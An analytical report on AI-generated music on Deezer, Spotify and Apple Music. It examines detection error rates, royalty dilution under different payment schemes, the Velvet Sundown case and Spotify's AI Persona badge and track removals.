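The share of flags that are wrong depends on how common AI music is. Suppose 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human tracks arrive on the same day. At Deezer's rates, the tool catches 89,820 of the AI tracks and wrongly flags up to 9 human ones, so at most about one flag in 10,000 is a mistake. If Deezer ran the tool on an old catalogue with 100 million human tracks and 1 million AI tracks, it would catch 998,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to 10,000 human ones, so at most about one flag in 100 would be a mistake. With the first detector's false positive rate of 0.3%, mistakes would make up 23% of the flags on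 that catalogue.

Deezer's miss rate implies that only 180 AI tracks a day go undetected, but that rate can hold only if uploaders use generators that the detector can recognise and don't alter the audio. If the detector missed a fifth of AI uploads, a count of 90,000 would exclude 22,500 more, and a quarter of the supposedly human uploads would be AI-generated.

When Deezer wrongly flags a musician's work as AI-generated, the musician loses their place in its recommendations, while AI tracks it misses can still be recommended. Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer Research, warn that a false positive can cause "irreparable financial and reputational harm", and advise against using detection scores as the sole basis for automated enforcement. Deezer nevertheless removes flagged tracks from recommendations automatically.

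### What happens to a flagged track

In June 2025, Deezer introduced a label that listeners see on albums but not on individual songs. According to Deezer (2026), the label means that its tool detected at least one track on the album as fully AI-generated. The company does not typically label music in which a person used AI for only some elements.

Deezer gives two reasons for labelling albums. The first, that fraudsters cannot easily work out which track triggered the label, makes sense. The second, that album labels reduce mistakes, is harder to follow. If one flagged track is enough to label an album, a human album of ten tracks has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong label at Deezer's stated error rate, roughly ten times the chance for a single track. Labelling albums reduces errors only if Deezer requires more evidence than one flag, and its explanation of the label mentions no such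 requirement.

Deezer also removes flagged tracks from its algorithmic recommendations, and its editors leave them out of playlists. It announced this plan in January 2025 and was carrying it out by June of that year, although Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) presented it as a promise. Deezer has also stopped keeping high-resolution copies of flagged tracks, according to ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*.

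Deezer withholds royalties for plays it judges fraudulent, whether a person or AI made the music, but real listeners' plays of tracks flagged as AI-generated still earn royalties. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* wrongly reported that every detected AI track loses its royalties. Deezer says the remaining effect of AI tracks on other artists' payments is minimal.

In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also take down AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those nobody had played for six months. The six-month rule could remove far more tracks, since most AI uploads never get a play. It also makes false positives more serious, because a little-known musician's song that is wrongly flagged loses recommendations that might have brought listeners, and Deezer could then delete it for lack of plays.

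The remaining flagged tracks still appear in search results. In October 2026 Deezer announced a setting, due before the end of the year, that will let users exclude AI tracks, albums and artists from their searches.

Deezer also sells the detector. The French royalty agency Sacem has licensed it, and the magazine Billboard uses it to identify AI music in its charts. Deezer therefore has a commercial interest in people seeing AI music as a serious problem, though this is no reason to think its counts are wrong.

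### The listener test

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries for Deezer. Participants heard three songs, two AI-generated and one human-made, and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025) reported that 97% failed. When they learned the result, 71% were surprised and 52% felt uncomfortable that they could not tell the difference.

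Three songs are too few to show that 97% of people cannot tell AI music from human music, which is how the result is usually summarized. Participants apparently had to judge all three correctly to pass, so someone who got two right counted as a failure. Someone guessing at random would pass one time in eight, or 12.5%. Only 3% passed, so as a group the participants did worse than guessing. If every answer had the same chance of being right, that chance would be about 31%.

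People who heard no difference would score close to chance. A score this far below chance suggests that something about these songs misled listeners, perhaps because the AI songs sounded more "human" than the human one. Participants may also have been able to answer "don't know", which would count as a failure and lower the pass rate. A stronger test would use dozens of songs and report how often people judged each one correctly. The result is still good evidence that listeners cannot be relied on to notice convincing AI songs, so a service without labels should not expect complaints to reveal them.

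### Why the low listening share says little about recommenders

Deezer says AI music accounts for a small share of listening because its algorithms and editors do not promote it. This is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it because there is none from before the policy. The first listening share Deezer published, 0.5%, dates from June 2025, when it was already excluding AI tracks from recommendations.

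Recommenders usually give a new track some trial plays, but Deezer's gives a flagged track none. The track can reach only bots and people who search for it, follow a link or already have it in a playlist. It would therefore get few plays whether or not listeners would have liked it.

AI music's share of listening later rose from 0.5% to between 1% and 3% while the exclusion was still in place. Deezer's recommendations are unlikely to have caused that increase. Possible causes include more bot activity, more people looking for AI songs they had heard elsewhere, and an improved detector that classified more existing plays as AI. Tracks that the detector misses make the figure too low, because Deezer still recommends them and counts their plays as human music.

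Many people who switch to Deezer from services with other policies on AI-generated music already have some in their playlists. The share was 43% in June 2026, as Terroy reported for Reuters. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) put it at nearly 57% of more than 53,000 new users by October. Deezer published that figure in November with an Ipsos survey in which 74% of streaming users thought that their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. The two groups are different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people have AI tracks without knowing it.

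However, one track is enough to put a person in the 57%, so the figure is almost no guide to how much AI music people play. Some of those tracks will be false positives. If someone has 1,000 human-made tracks, a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of flagging at least one. Errors at that rate could explain only a small part of the 57%. The other tracks could have come from a rival's recommender, a friend's playlist or a song that went viral, and Deezer's data do not distinguish between these sources.

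Deezer could measure a recommender's effect directly by leaving flagged tracks in the recommendations of a small, random group of listeners and comparing their plays and skips with everyone else's. It has not announced such a test.

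## How much AI tracks take from the royalty pool

Deezer says that AI-generated tracks barely affect what other artists earn from its service. This can be checked with simple algebra, because under pro rata payment the loss depends only on the AI tracks' share of the plays that earn royalties.

### Dilution without fraud

Royalty dilution is the loss to other rights holders when added plays claim part of a shared pool. It overlaps only partly with fraud, which concerns where the plays came from. An uploader who uses bots to stream an AI song takes money from other artists by breaking the rules. A person who likes the same song and plays it fifty times also reduces other artists' income, but breaks no rule. Better fraud detection would stop only the first loss. In February 2026 several artists' groups published an open letter called "Say No To Suno", which Michigan Public quotes as saying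 that AI content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists", a complaint that applies to both kinds of play.

Suppose a service has a royalty pool of P euros, H paid plays of human-made music and A paid plays of AI tracks. Without the AI plays, human rights holders would share the whole of P. With them, they receive

P × H ÷ (H + A) = P × (1 − a)

where a = A ÷ (H + A) is the AI tracks' share of all paid plays. Everyone else's income therefore falls by the fraction a.

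On Deezer, AI tracks receive 1% to 3% of all plays. If the company paid for every one of them, other rights holders would lose 1% to 3% of their income. It withholds payment for plays it judges fraudulent, which in 2025 were up to 85% of the plays of AI tracks. Removing a fraction f of the AI plays shrinks the total as well, so the remaining loss is

a × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − a × f)

If Deezer filters out 85% of the streams on AI tracks (f = 85%), musicians lose between 0.15% and 0.46% of their royalties. A musician who would otherwise earn €1,000 a year from Deezer loses €1.50 to €4.60, compared with €10 to €30 if Deezer filtered nothing.

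The 85% was a monthly maximum, so these figures understate the loss. If the average were 70%, the loss would be 0.30% to 0.92%. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says that fraudulent plays have no impact on legitimate artists' earnings, but this is true only of the fake plays that Deezer catches. Still, "minimal" is a fair description of a loss under 1%.

### Why half the uploads do not take half the money

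AI tracks can make up half of Deezer's uploads without taking half the royalties, because royalties depend on plays and most tracks get very few. According to Advanced Television's *How the music Industry is battling AI music flood*, about 90% of the roughly 230 million tracks on streaming services get fewer than 1,000 streams a year, while the top 0.2%, or about 460,000 tracks, account for 60% to 80% of all listening. Nearly all new uploads, whether made by AI or people, fall into the 90%.

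OC&C Strategy Consultants' *AI in Music Machines vs Musicians* (2026) estimated that AI tracks could reach 5% of all tracks on streaming services while remaining an insignificant share of listening. If 5% of tracks had 0.5% of the plays, the average AI track would get about a tenth as many plays as the average human one. Most human tracks would get fewer plays than the human average, because a small number of hits pull it up.

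Confusing uploads with plays can produce very large estimates of the damage. For *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms*, McEvoy (2025) interviewed Morgan Hayduk, co-chief executive of the fraud-detection company Beatdapp, who thought that the AI share of uploads to Deezer, then 18%, largely held across the industry. He valued each point of market share at "a couple hundred million US dollars" and put the loss at a billion dollars a year or more. At $200 million a point, that loss would require AI tracks to have five points of market share, but they had only about half a point of Deezer's plays that June. Half a point is worth $100 million, before any service withholds payment for fake plays.

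A billion dollars is more plausible as an estimate of all streaming fraud, including fraud with human-made music. Deezer found that 8% of its plays in 2025 were fraudulent. If the share were the same across the industry and the services caught none of it, those plays would be worth $1.6 billion at Hayduk's rate.

### Apple Music's figures

Apple Music has a similar gap between uploads and listening. In an interview published in April 2026, its vice-president Oliver Schusser said that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" but received less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*. TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* reported this as only 0.5% of users engaging with AI music. The two measures differ because many people could each play one AI song and still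 account for a tiny share of listening.

An open letter from Apple in May put AI tracks at "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, repeated a figure of under 0.5% in August. If the royalty pool is fixed, other rights holders on Apple Music would lose less than 0.5% of their royalties, even if Apple paid for every AI play.

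Apple's figure looks much lower than Deezer's 1% to 3%, but Deezer's includes fraudulent plays that it later removes, and Apple's may not. If Apple leaves them out, the comparable range for Deezer is 0.15% to 0.46%, and the two services roughly agree.

The Apple figures are weak evidence that few people want to hear AI music, though Barmack (2026) interprets them that way in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*. Most human-made uploads also get hardly any plays, and people cannot reject a song they have never come across.

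### When the pool is not fixed

The formula assumes a fixed pool, so human musicians lose almost the same amount whether people play AI tracks in addition to their usual music or in place of it. Suppose a pool of €1,000 pays for 100,000 human plays. If listeners add 1,000 AI plays, the AI share is 0.99% and human musicians lose €9.90. If 1,000 AI plays replace human ones, the AI share is 1% and the loss is €10.

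Who loses income depends on whether AI plays add to human plays or replace them. Extra plays lower the value of every play, so each musician's income falls by the same 0.99%. When AI plays replace human ones, the value of a play stays at one cent and only the musicians who lost plays lose income. If a pianist would have had 5,000 plays and AI tracks take 1,000 of them, the pianist loses a fifth of their income and nobody else loses anything. The R&B singer SZA was worried about this kind of loss when she complained about AI covers of songs that Olivia Dean had just released. "She can't even collect the streams," SZA said, according to Michigan Public.

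AI tracks that recommenders choose probably replace other tracks more often than they add to total listening. Someone who plays music during an hour of work hears an hour of music whatever the algorithm chooses, so each AI track replaces another track. A person who looks up an AI song out of curiosity is more likely to be adding to their usual listening. A loss that averages 0.5% across a service could therefore be far larger for people who make background music, and the published totals would not show this.

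AI music can also change the number of subscribers. If it makes the pool grow by a fraction g, human rights holders receive

P × (1 + g) × (1 − a)

and they come out ahead only if g is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). At an AI share of 3%, the pool has to grow by about 3.1%. The investment bank Citi expects AI features to improve engagement and retention on streaming services and perhaps bring in new revenue. Its argument is mainly about tools that let listeners make music themselves, though, and says little about whether anyone subscribes in order to hear uploaded AI tracks.

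The limited evidence on that point suggests that few people would. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2* describes a 2026 study by Friedrichsen and colleagues, which found that Germans were less willing to pay for AI music than for human-made music, although electronic music listeners were largely indifferent to which they heard. In an Ipsos survey that Wendel reported in November 2026, 61% of streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down five points in a year. Such plays take a share of the royalty pool but don't necessarily lead to subscriptions.

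Cancellations could reduce royalties more than dilution does. If AI tracks take 0.46% of paid plays and also drive away 1% of subscribers, rights holders of human-made music lose about 1.5% of their royalties, mostly from the cancellations. In the same survey, 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Wanting a filter is a much weaker reaction than cancelling a subscription, but if even a small fraction of these users left, the loss would exceed the dilution on Deezer.

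### The same plays under three payment schemes

How much an AI uploader earns also depends on how the service divides the money. Imagine a service with three subscribers who each pay €10 a month, with €7 of each subscription going to royalties. *New methods to compensate artists in music streaming platforms* (2025) gives the usual share as 65% to 70%. Ana plays 200 tracks, all by human musicians. Ben plays 800, of which 200 are by an AI uploader whose music he likes. The third subscriber is a bot run by the uploader, and it plays the uploader's tracks 9,000 times.

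Pro rata payment pools all the fees, while user-centric payment keeps each subscriber's €7 separate. A third scheme, artist-centric payment, keeps the common pool but gives some plays more weight than others to favour music that fans value. Deezer uses such a scheme, and McEvoy explains that plays beyond a user's first 1,000 earn royalties at a much lower rate. For simplicity, the table gives those plays no weight.

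| Scheme | Human musicians, no bot | Human musicians, with bot | AI uploader, no bot | AI uploader, with bot | Uploader's profit from the bot after its €10 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata | €11.20 | €1.68 | €2.80 | €19.32 | €6.52 |
| User-centric | €12.25 | €12.25 | €1.75 | €8.75 | −€3.00 |
| Artist-centric, 1,000-play cap | €11.20 | €8.40 | €2.80 | €12.60 | −€0.20 |

Under pro rata payment, the bot takes most of the human musicians' money, even though its fee increases the pool by 50%. Under user-centric payment, the musicians lose nothing, and the uploader loses €3 by running the bot.

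No scheme prevents Ben's plays from diluting the pool, since he is a real listener. Without the bot, his 200 AI plays cost human musicians €2.80 under pro rata and €1.75 under user-centric payment. Half of the €2.80 comes out of Ana's fee, although she played no AI music. User-centric payment prevents that, but it doesn't always pay AI uploaders less. If Ana gave a quarter of her 200 plays to the uploader and Ben gave none, the uploader would receive €0.70 under pro rata and €1.75 under user-centric payment. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) cites research showing that pro rata favours artists whose fans listen a lot, and a finding that user-centric payment shifts money from curated plays to plays that listeners choose for themselves. An AI track that got most of its plays from playlists would therefore probably earn less under user-centric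 payment.

The example exaggerates the power of one bot, because a third of the customers are fake. On a large service, one more account hardly changes what a play is worth. If the average subscriber plays 500 tracks a month and contributes €7 to the pool, each play earns 1.4 cents. A €10 account then makes a profit once it plays more than about 714 tracks, which is 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43, times the average. Hao Yu proves a general version of this rule in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule*. Fraud does not pay for a small uploader if the platform detects every fake account that plays more than

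average plays × cost of a fake account ÷ the part of its fee that reaches the pool

This is a demanding standard, since plenty of real people must listen 43% more than average. Platforms can't simply treat heavy listening as fraud.

On this imaginary service, a cap of 1,000 plays a month is too high to make bots unprofitable, because a capped bot still earns €14 on a €10 subscription. The cap would work better where each play is worth less. At the half cent a play that Michael Smith assumed in 2017, a capped account would earn $5 a month instead of the $95 in his forecast. That is less than an ordinary subscription costs, though perhaps not less than one place on a family plan.

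Yu also shows that pro rata payment limits the number of fake plays, because each one makes the rest worth less, but the limit is loose. If bots can make 1,000 plays unnoticed and real subscribers average 500, Yu's formula allows up to 1.33 fake plays for every real one. To discourage fraud, Yu proposes dividing part of the money pro rata and the rest by the user-centric method. With these numbers, fraud is unprofitable if the pro rata part is about 43% or less.

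The investment bank Goldman Sachs argued in *Music in the Air* (2024) that the industry would need to modernise pro rata payment, partly because generative AI was likely to bring more uploads. Apple Music has defended the existing method to artists. It says that the alternatives it analysed would redistribute only a limited amount, mostly to a small number of labels, and would end the payment of the same rate for every play of a song. It is right about the rate, since under user-centric payment a play by Ana is worth 3.5 cents and a play by Ben less than one cent. Apple also says that a new formula doesn't increase the total that creators earn, which is true of any way of dividing a fixed pool.

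### Spotify's 1,000-play minimum

Spotify pays no recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams a year, and Yu points out that it also leaves their streams out of the total by which it divides the pool. Plays of these tracks therefore don't reduce what other tracks earn.

This matters for AI music because so much of it gets very few plays. The royalties those tracks would have earned go to the rights holders of tracks that qualify, so AI tracks could have 1% of Spotify's plays and earn well under 1% of its recording royalties. If 40% of AI music's plays and 2% of human-made music's plays were of tracks below the threshold, that 1% of plays would earn about 0.6% of the royalties.

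The rule applies equally to human musicians. At €0.004 a play, a musician whose song gets 900 plays a year loses about €3.60, which better-known acts share.

Unlike an uploader who relies on real listeners, one with bots can choose which tracks get played, and a few fake plays are very valuable for a track just below the minimum. If a track has 800 real plays, 200 fake ones qualify all 1,000 for payment. The payment is €4, or two cents per fake play, five times the normal rate.

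Yu reaches a similar conclusion about the whole market. A low threshold doesn't affect those who would have cheated anyway, because they already pass it. If it is slightly higher than the level they would otherwise reach, they buy just enough fake plays to qualify, so total fraud rises and every artist ends up worse off. The model leaves out two of Spotify's other defences: the secret minimum number of separate listeners and the charges for artificial streaming. Both make topping up a track with bots riskier than it is in the model.

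### The forecasts for 2028

The measured losses are far below a forecast that Deezer often quotes in its announcements. In December 2024, CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* put 24% of music creators' revenues at risk by 2028. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' and composers' collecting societies, commissioned the study from the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators*, "creators" here means songwriters, so any losses to recording artists would come on top of the forecast €4 billion a year.

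CISAC has an interest in the result, since its members depend on songwriters' royalties, and it used the study to call for laws that protect creators. An earlier study for the German and French collecting societies, GEMA and Sacem, produced a similar figure, with 27% of revenue at risk and a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for their members by 2028. Because both forecasts come from organisations with the same interest, their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

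Streaming data cannot show whether the 24% figure is right, because songwriters also earn money from radio, films and advertisements. If an advertiser generates a jingle instead of commissioning one, a composer loses the whole fee, and the loss does not appear in streaming data. With a fixed pool, a 24% loss of streaming royalties would require AI tracks to have 24% of paid plays. On Deezer, they had 1% to 3% of all plays in 2026, and probably less than 1% of the plays it paid for after removing fraudulent ones.

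The share could still grow, although in October 2026 Wendel gave the same range that Deezer had announced in January. If the share was 3% that October and doubled every year, it would be about 12% in late 2028, half the share needed for the forecast to come true.

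## Spotify: from recommending AI artists to excluding them

Spotify, the largest streaming service, provides better evidence of what a recommender does with AI music when nobody intervenes, which Deezer's data cannot show. It had no general rule against recommending invented AI artists until September 2026, and in June 2025 some users found such an artist in their personalised playlists.

### The Velvet Sundown

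The Velvet Sundown was an invented band that played folk and country rock in the style of the early 1970s. It released albums on 5 and 20 June 2025, according to The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown’s AI saga is 2025’s weirdest music story* (2025), and its Spotify page named four musicians, none of whom existed. By the end of June it had 400,000 monthly listeners. That number reached a million by 7 July and later exceeded 1.4 million, according to Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown*.

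Listeners exposed the band. Reddit users came across its songs in Discover Weekly, a playlist that Spotify's software compiles for each user every Monday, and could find almost nothing about the musicians outside Spotify. On 27 June the band opened an Instagram account with pictures that looked AI-generated, as JOE reported, and its biography quoted praise that Billboard had never published. Deezer's detector flagged the tracks as possibly AI-generated. In early July the band admitted to being a "synthetic music project" and rewrote its Spotify biography to acknowledge that AI had composed and voiced all the music.

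On 30 June, Ingham (2025) reported in *The AI music problem on Spotify (and other streaming platforms) is worse* that Aventhis, another artist who does not exist, also had over a million monthly listeners.

### Where the band's plays came from

The Reddit reports are good evidence that Spotify's recommender brought the songs to some people who had not looked for them, but they don't show how many. Commentators' explanations for the band's rise are all inferences.

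Playlists made by other users probably contributed to The Velvet Sundown's rise. PC Gamer found the band on anonymous playlists that were popular largely because of the real acts on them, so people who came for famous songs heard the band in between. Can't Get Much Higher's *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?* argues that the band did not buy its plays and that such playlists are a common way to trigger Spotify's algorithms, because they produce the engagement that the algorithms respond to. If so, the recommender amplified a rise that playlist curators started.

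Other explanations give Spotify a larger role. According to American Songwriter's *Viral Indie Rock Band With Over 1 Million Monthly Spotify Listeners*, former Spotify data specialist Glenn McDonald thought a likely cause was that the company accepts payments to boost placement. He added that Spotify increasingly lets an algorithm choose songs by how they sound, which would help a band that closely imitates a popular style. The distributor RouteNote, in *Mystery of The Velvet Sundown and their 750k Monthly Listeners*, suspected Discovery Mode, Spotify's commission scheme for priority songs. Louder's *There's a band with more than half a million monthly listeners* suggested bots as a possible cause. Spotify shows artists where their streams come from, so the company and the people behind the band could have settled the question.

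The monthly listener count is a weak measure. It includes everyone who has played a song in the past 28 days, so a person who left a playlist running counts as much as a fan. The rapper Russ, quoted in Louder, called it "essentially monthly impressions". Spotify had 696 million users at the time (Michigan Public, 2025), so a million listeners meant about one user in 700 had heard one of the band's songs. A few popular playlists or a slight bias in the recommender could produce that many listeners. If each listener played one song, the band would have earned about $4,000 at $0.004 a play.

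After the end of June, many people must also have searched for the band because they had read that it was fake. The first 400,000 listeners are therefore better evidence about playlists and recommendations than the later million.

Even less is known about Sienna Rose, a soul singer with no record of live performances. In January 2026 the BBC reported that three of her songs were on Spotify's Viral 50 chart and that Deezer had flagged many of her tracks as AI-generated. Her case is evidence that a suspected AI singer can become popular on Spotify, but it is hardly any evidence about whether recommendations helped, because the chart reflects how quickly people are playing and sharing a song, not how they first found it.

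### How often Spotify recommended AI tracks

Much stronger evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago study of the whole service. The researchers used a public Spotify interface that returns the songs the service recommends after a given track. In November 2025 they started with 200,000 tracks from Spotify's official playlists in 75 countries and followed the recommendations until no new songs appeared. The main network had 33 million tracks and 3.5 billion links between them. To identify AI music, the researchers looked up tracks released since January 2024 in Deezer's catalog and used its AI label. They could do this for 77% of those tracks.

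AI tracks made up 5.1% of Spotify's catalogue but only 1.2% of the recommendation network. Part of this gap exists because the network contains relatively few recent songs of any kind. But Wu and colleagues' totals imply that about 4% of AI tracks were in the network, compared with about 15% of other tracks released since the start of 2024, so age doesn't explain the whole gap. They conclude that listeners still strongly prefer human-made music. That may be so, but a recommender also has little basis for linking to a track that hardly anyone has played, and 93% of AI tracks had fewer than 1,000 plays.

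Within the network, 84% of human-made tracks had no links to AI tracks. An AI track linked to 36 other AI tracks on average, nearly 40% of its recommendations. Shared genres mostly did not explain this. In the researchers' model, starting from an AI track multiplied the odds that the next recommendation was also AI by about 95, while going from no genre similarity to complete similarity less than doubled them. AI tracks may still sound alike in ways that genre labels miss, or the same people may be playing them.

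The researchers then simulated 500,000 listeners who each started with a popular human-made song and accepted 20 recommendations in a row, chosen at random from the links. Only 4.4% of these sessions, each about an hour long, included an AI track. Once a session reached an AI track, the next song had a 39% chance of also being AI.

These two figures imply that roughly one recommended song in 275 was AI-generated. Someone who listened for an hour every day, with the same 4.4% chance each day, would have about a 74% chance of hearing at least one AI track in a month. Many people could therefore notice AI tracks and complain about them, even though such tracks were a tiny share of listening.

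The simulation does not reproduce what real users hear. Its recommendations were not personalised, and its listeners never skipped and always started with well-known songs. Real users might hear AI tracks much more often if they play a lot of obscure background music or have already played a few AI tracks.

Using play counts, Wu and colleagues estimate that AI music received a similarly small share of Spotify's royalties, about 0.3% in each month from January to May 2026, or roughly $13.4 million in total. This is close to AI music's share on Apple Music, and on Deezer after Deezer removes fraudulent plays. The estimate includes any fake plays that Spotify had not caught, and misses AI tracks that Deezer's detector had not recognised.

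AI musicians also seem to gain fewer fans from a hit. After a human musician's first big hit, the typical daily plays of their later songs were 16 times those of their earlier ones, compared with 5 times for AI musicians. More people may hear AI hits passively, on playlists or in automatic queues, and not look for the artist's other songs. They may also like the other songs less.

### Cheap music on mood playlists

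The suspicion that Spotify gains from anonymous music is older than the current AI generators. In December 2024, the journalist Liz Pelly published an investigation in Harper's Magazine into what she said was an internal Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. According to MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs*, which summarises her account, Spotify had worked with stock music companies since 2017 to supply background tracks for its own playlists, including Deep Focus, Cocktail Jazz and Bossa Nova Dinner, and had pressed its editors to use more of them. Many tracks appeared under invented names, which is why critics call the musicians "ghost artists". In 2022, the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that about 20 songwriters were behind more than 500 such artist profiles. Some Spotify employees refused to take part in the programme, according to TechRadar's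 *Spotify has been filling your recommendations with fake artists*.

Spotify would benefit because these tracks cost it less. The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024) describes lower royalty rates, while MIDiA Research describes a flat fee. If a fifth of the plays on a sleep playlist came from tracks licensed at half the usual rate, the playlist would cost a tenth less. Spotify could keep the difference unless it returned the money to the royalty pool. It would also depend less on the major labels.

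Spotify replied that its editors choose music that "positively resonates" with users, that it licenses background music from rights holders like any other music, and that none of these agreements promises a place on a playlist. It said that listening to music from these partners had stayed "consistent, and low" for a decade, and that artists were free to use pseudonyms. Much of Pelly's account is compatible with this reply. Spotify can encourage its editors to choose cheap tracks without promising suppliers anything, and it did not say how low the listening was. It also did not deny paying less for some of the music, saying only that the terms of each agreement vary.

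When The Velvet Sundown appeared, some people accused Spotify of padding its playlists with ghost artists again. But a track that arrives through an ordinary distributor earns the same share of the royalty pool per play whether a person or a machine made it. Spotify therefore saves nothing by recommending it unless the uploader has accepted a lower rate, for example through Discovery Mode, and there is no evidence that the band did. Perfect Fit Content is a reason to ask what Spotify pays for AI tracks, but it isn't evidence that Spotify promoted The Velvet Sundown.

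### From spam rules to the "AI Persona" badge

On 25 September 2025, Spotify announced a new spam filter, optional AI credits and stricter rules on voice cloning. The filter would identify uploaders who used tactics such as mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, and the recommender would then stop suggesting their music. Spotify planned to introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people. It also said that it treated all music equally "regardless of the tools used to make it". These rules would probably not have caught The Velvet Sundown, which released only a few albums in a summer.

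Complaints continued. Tangermann's *Eat Your Slop, Piggies*, published that October, quoted a subscriber who called Discover Weekly "unusable". Such complaints are weak evidence about the filter, because it had barely started and people who are happy with their playlists rarely post about them.

In November and December 2025, Wu and colleagues submitted 88 AI-generated songs by invented artists to 11 distributors. The distributors approved 73, and Spotify accepted all 73. The researchers uploaded no more than two songs a day to each distributor, so a filter aimed at mass uploading was unlikely to flag them.

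On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for profiles that present an artist who is not a real person. The company said that listeners disliked discovering that an apparently human artist was AI-generated, and Fortune (2026) mentioned The Velvet Sundown in its report. From mid-September the badge appeared on profiles, in search results and beside tracks in playlists. By default, Spotify leaves badged artists out of its editors' playlists and algorithmic recommendations, but it may still recommend an AI persona's songs to users who follow that persona.

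Artists can declare their own persona. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, beginning with those above an undisclosed audience threshold, and artists can appeal. Spotify can still say it treats all tools equally, because the badge depends on who the artist appears to be. In practice, Spotify used to recommend invented singers with entirely generated songs like any other artist, and now excludes them by default.

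### The 75 million and the 50 million

On 20 October 2026 Spotify reported on the first year of these measures. It had removed more than 75 million tracks from the service and excluded more than 50 million others from recommendations. It had also given AI Persona badges to thousands of profiles and verified 300,000 artists as real people.

The October total of 75 million removed tracks is almost certainly an old figure. In September 2025 Spotify said it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. Bushey (2026), in *Spotify unleashes new feature to tackle surge of AI-generated music*, gave the same number for the last 12 months in April 2026, and TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI ‘slop’ tracks from its platform* (2026) repeated it in July. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) points out that Spotify gave no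 period for the October total. If Spotify had removed another 75 million tracks since September 2025, it could have announced 150 million. It may have removed nearly the same number in a second year, but nothing in the statement supports this. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, dates the removals to "earlier this year" in one place and to the last year in another.

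In 2025 Spotify described the 75 million tracks it had removed as "spammy", and several of the spam tactics it lists need no AI, so the figure is not a count of AI music. The total probably also includes many older tracks. TechSpot put uploads at around 100,000 a day, or about 37 million a year, so deleting every track uploaded in a year would account for only half of the 75 million.

The 50 million exclusions are new, but they too seem to cover much more than AI music. The Chicago team's percentages imply about 9.5 million AI tracks on Spotify in late 2025, with about 200,000 more arriving each week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 20 million by October 2026. Spotify may count copies of a recording separately, and Deezer's labels miss some AI tracks, but a large part of the 50 million is probably ordinary spam. The exclusions may also have little effect on listening, since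 most such tracks had few plays.

Spotify's account of how it chose the tracks implies that its recommender had been offering such tracks to listeners. Paul (2026), in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*, quotes the company as saying that it studied the tracks listeners "were skipping, ignoring, or telling us they didn't want to hear" and found that these were consistently slop or spam. The finding is partly circular because the same statement, quoted in Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026), lists listener engagement among the signals that identify slop. The other signals are upload patterns, track information and several outside AI detectors, whose limitations Spotify acknowledges.

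A filter that relies on skips works best against music that annoys people. In an interview with KQED, Pelly distinguished between music that listeners like and music they are statistically unlikely to skip. A generated piano track that plays quietly while someone works could easily pass such a filter.

### Music that the badge does not cover

The badge moves disclosure from the track to the artist profile, as PPC Land (2026) observed, so Spotify's treatment of a generated song depends on the artist it is credited to. The table applies Spotify's published rules to five cases.

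| Profile | Music | AI Persona badge | Recommended by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real musician | Human-made | No | Yes |
| Real musician | Fully AI-generated | No | Yes, unless Spotify classes it as slop or spam |
| Invented person with realistic AI photos | Fully AI-generated | Yes, once declared or identified | No |
| Invented person with realistic AI photos | Human-made | Yes, once declared or identified | No |
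| Pseudonym with a drawing or landscape | Fully AI-generated | Apparently not, unless the uploader declares it | Yes, unless Spotify classes it as slop or spam |

Spotify says its reviewers look for "photorealistic AI-generated identities", which a relaxation channel with a picture of a lake does not have. This matters for mood playlists, where listeners rarely care who the artist is. MIDiA Research expected AI to replace human-made background music because it would cost even less. If a supplier of such music switched to an AI generator and kept its pseudonyms, the badge would not necessarily reveal the change.

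In the Chicago data, around 105,000 of the roughly 371,000 artists with at least one AI track had also released human-made music. Most of these are presumably real people, so more than a quarter of the artists who release AI music would probably not qualify for a badge. The other 266,000 had released only AI tracks, though some of them must also be real people using their own names. If Spotify had badged 9,000 profiles, it would have covered about 3% of this group. That small share is less of a failure than it sounds, because Spotify started with the profiles that had larger audiences, and most AI acts have almost no listeners.

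Spotify says that over 99% of the artists listeners actively search for are verified. That is reassuring about search, but Discover Weekly recommends songs that listeners did not search for.

Some reports have confused personas with music. Houghton wrote that Spotify keeps fully synthetic tracks off its editorial playlists, but the published rule excludes badged personas and whatever the company classes as slop or spam. Excluded tracks stay in the catalogue and still earn royalties from legitimate plays. Spotify is also testing a tool that lets artists approve releases in advance, to address the separate problem of uploaders planting tracks on real musicians' pages.

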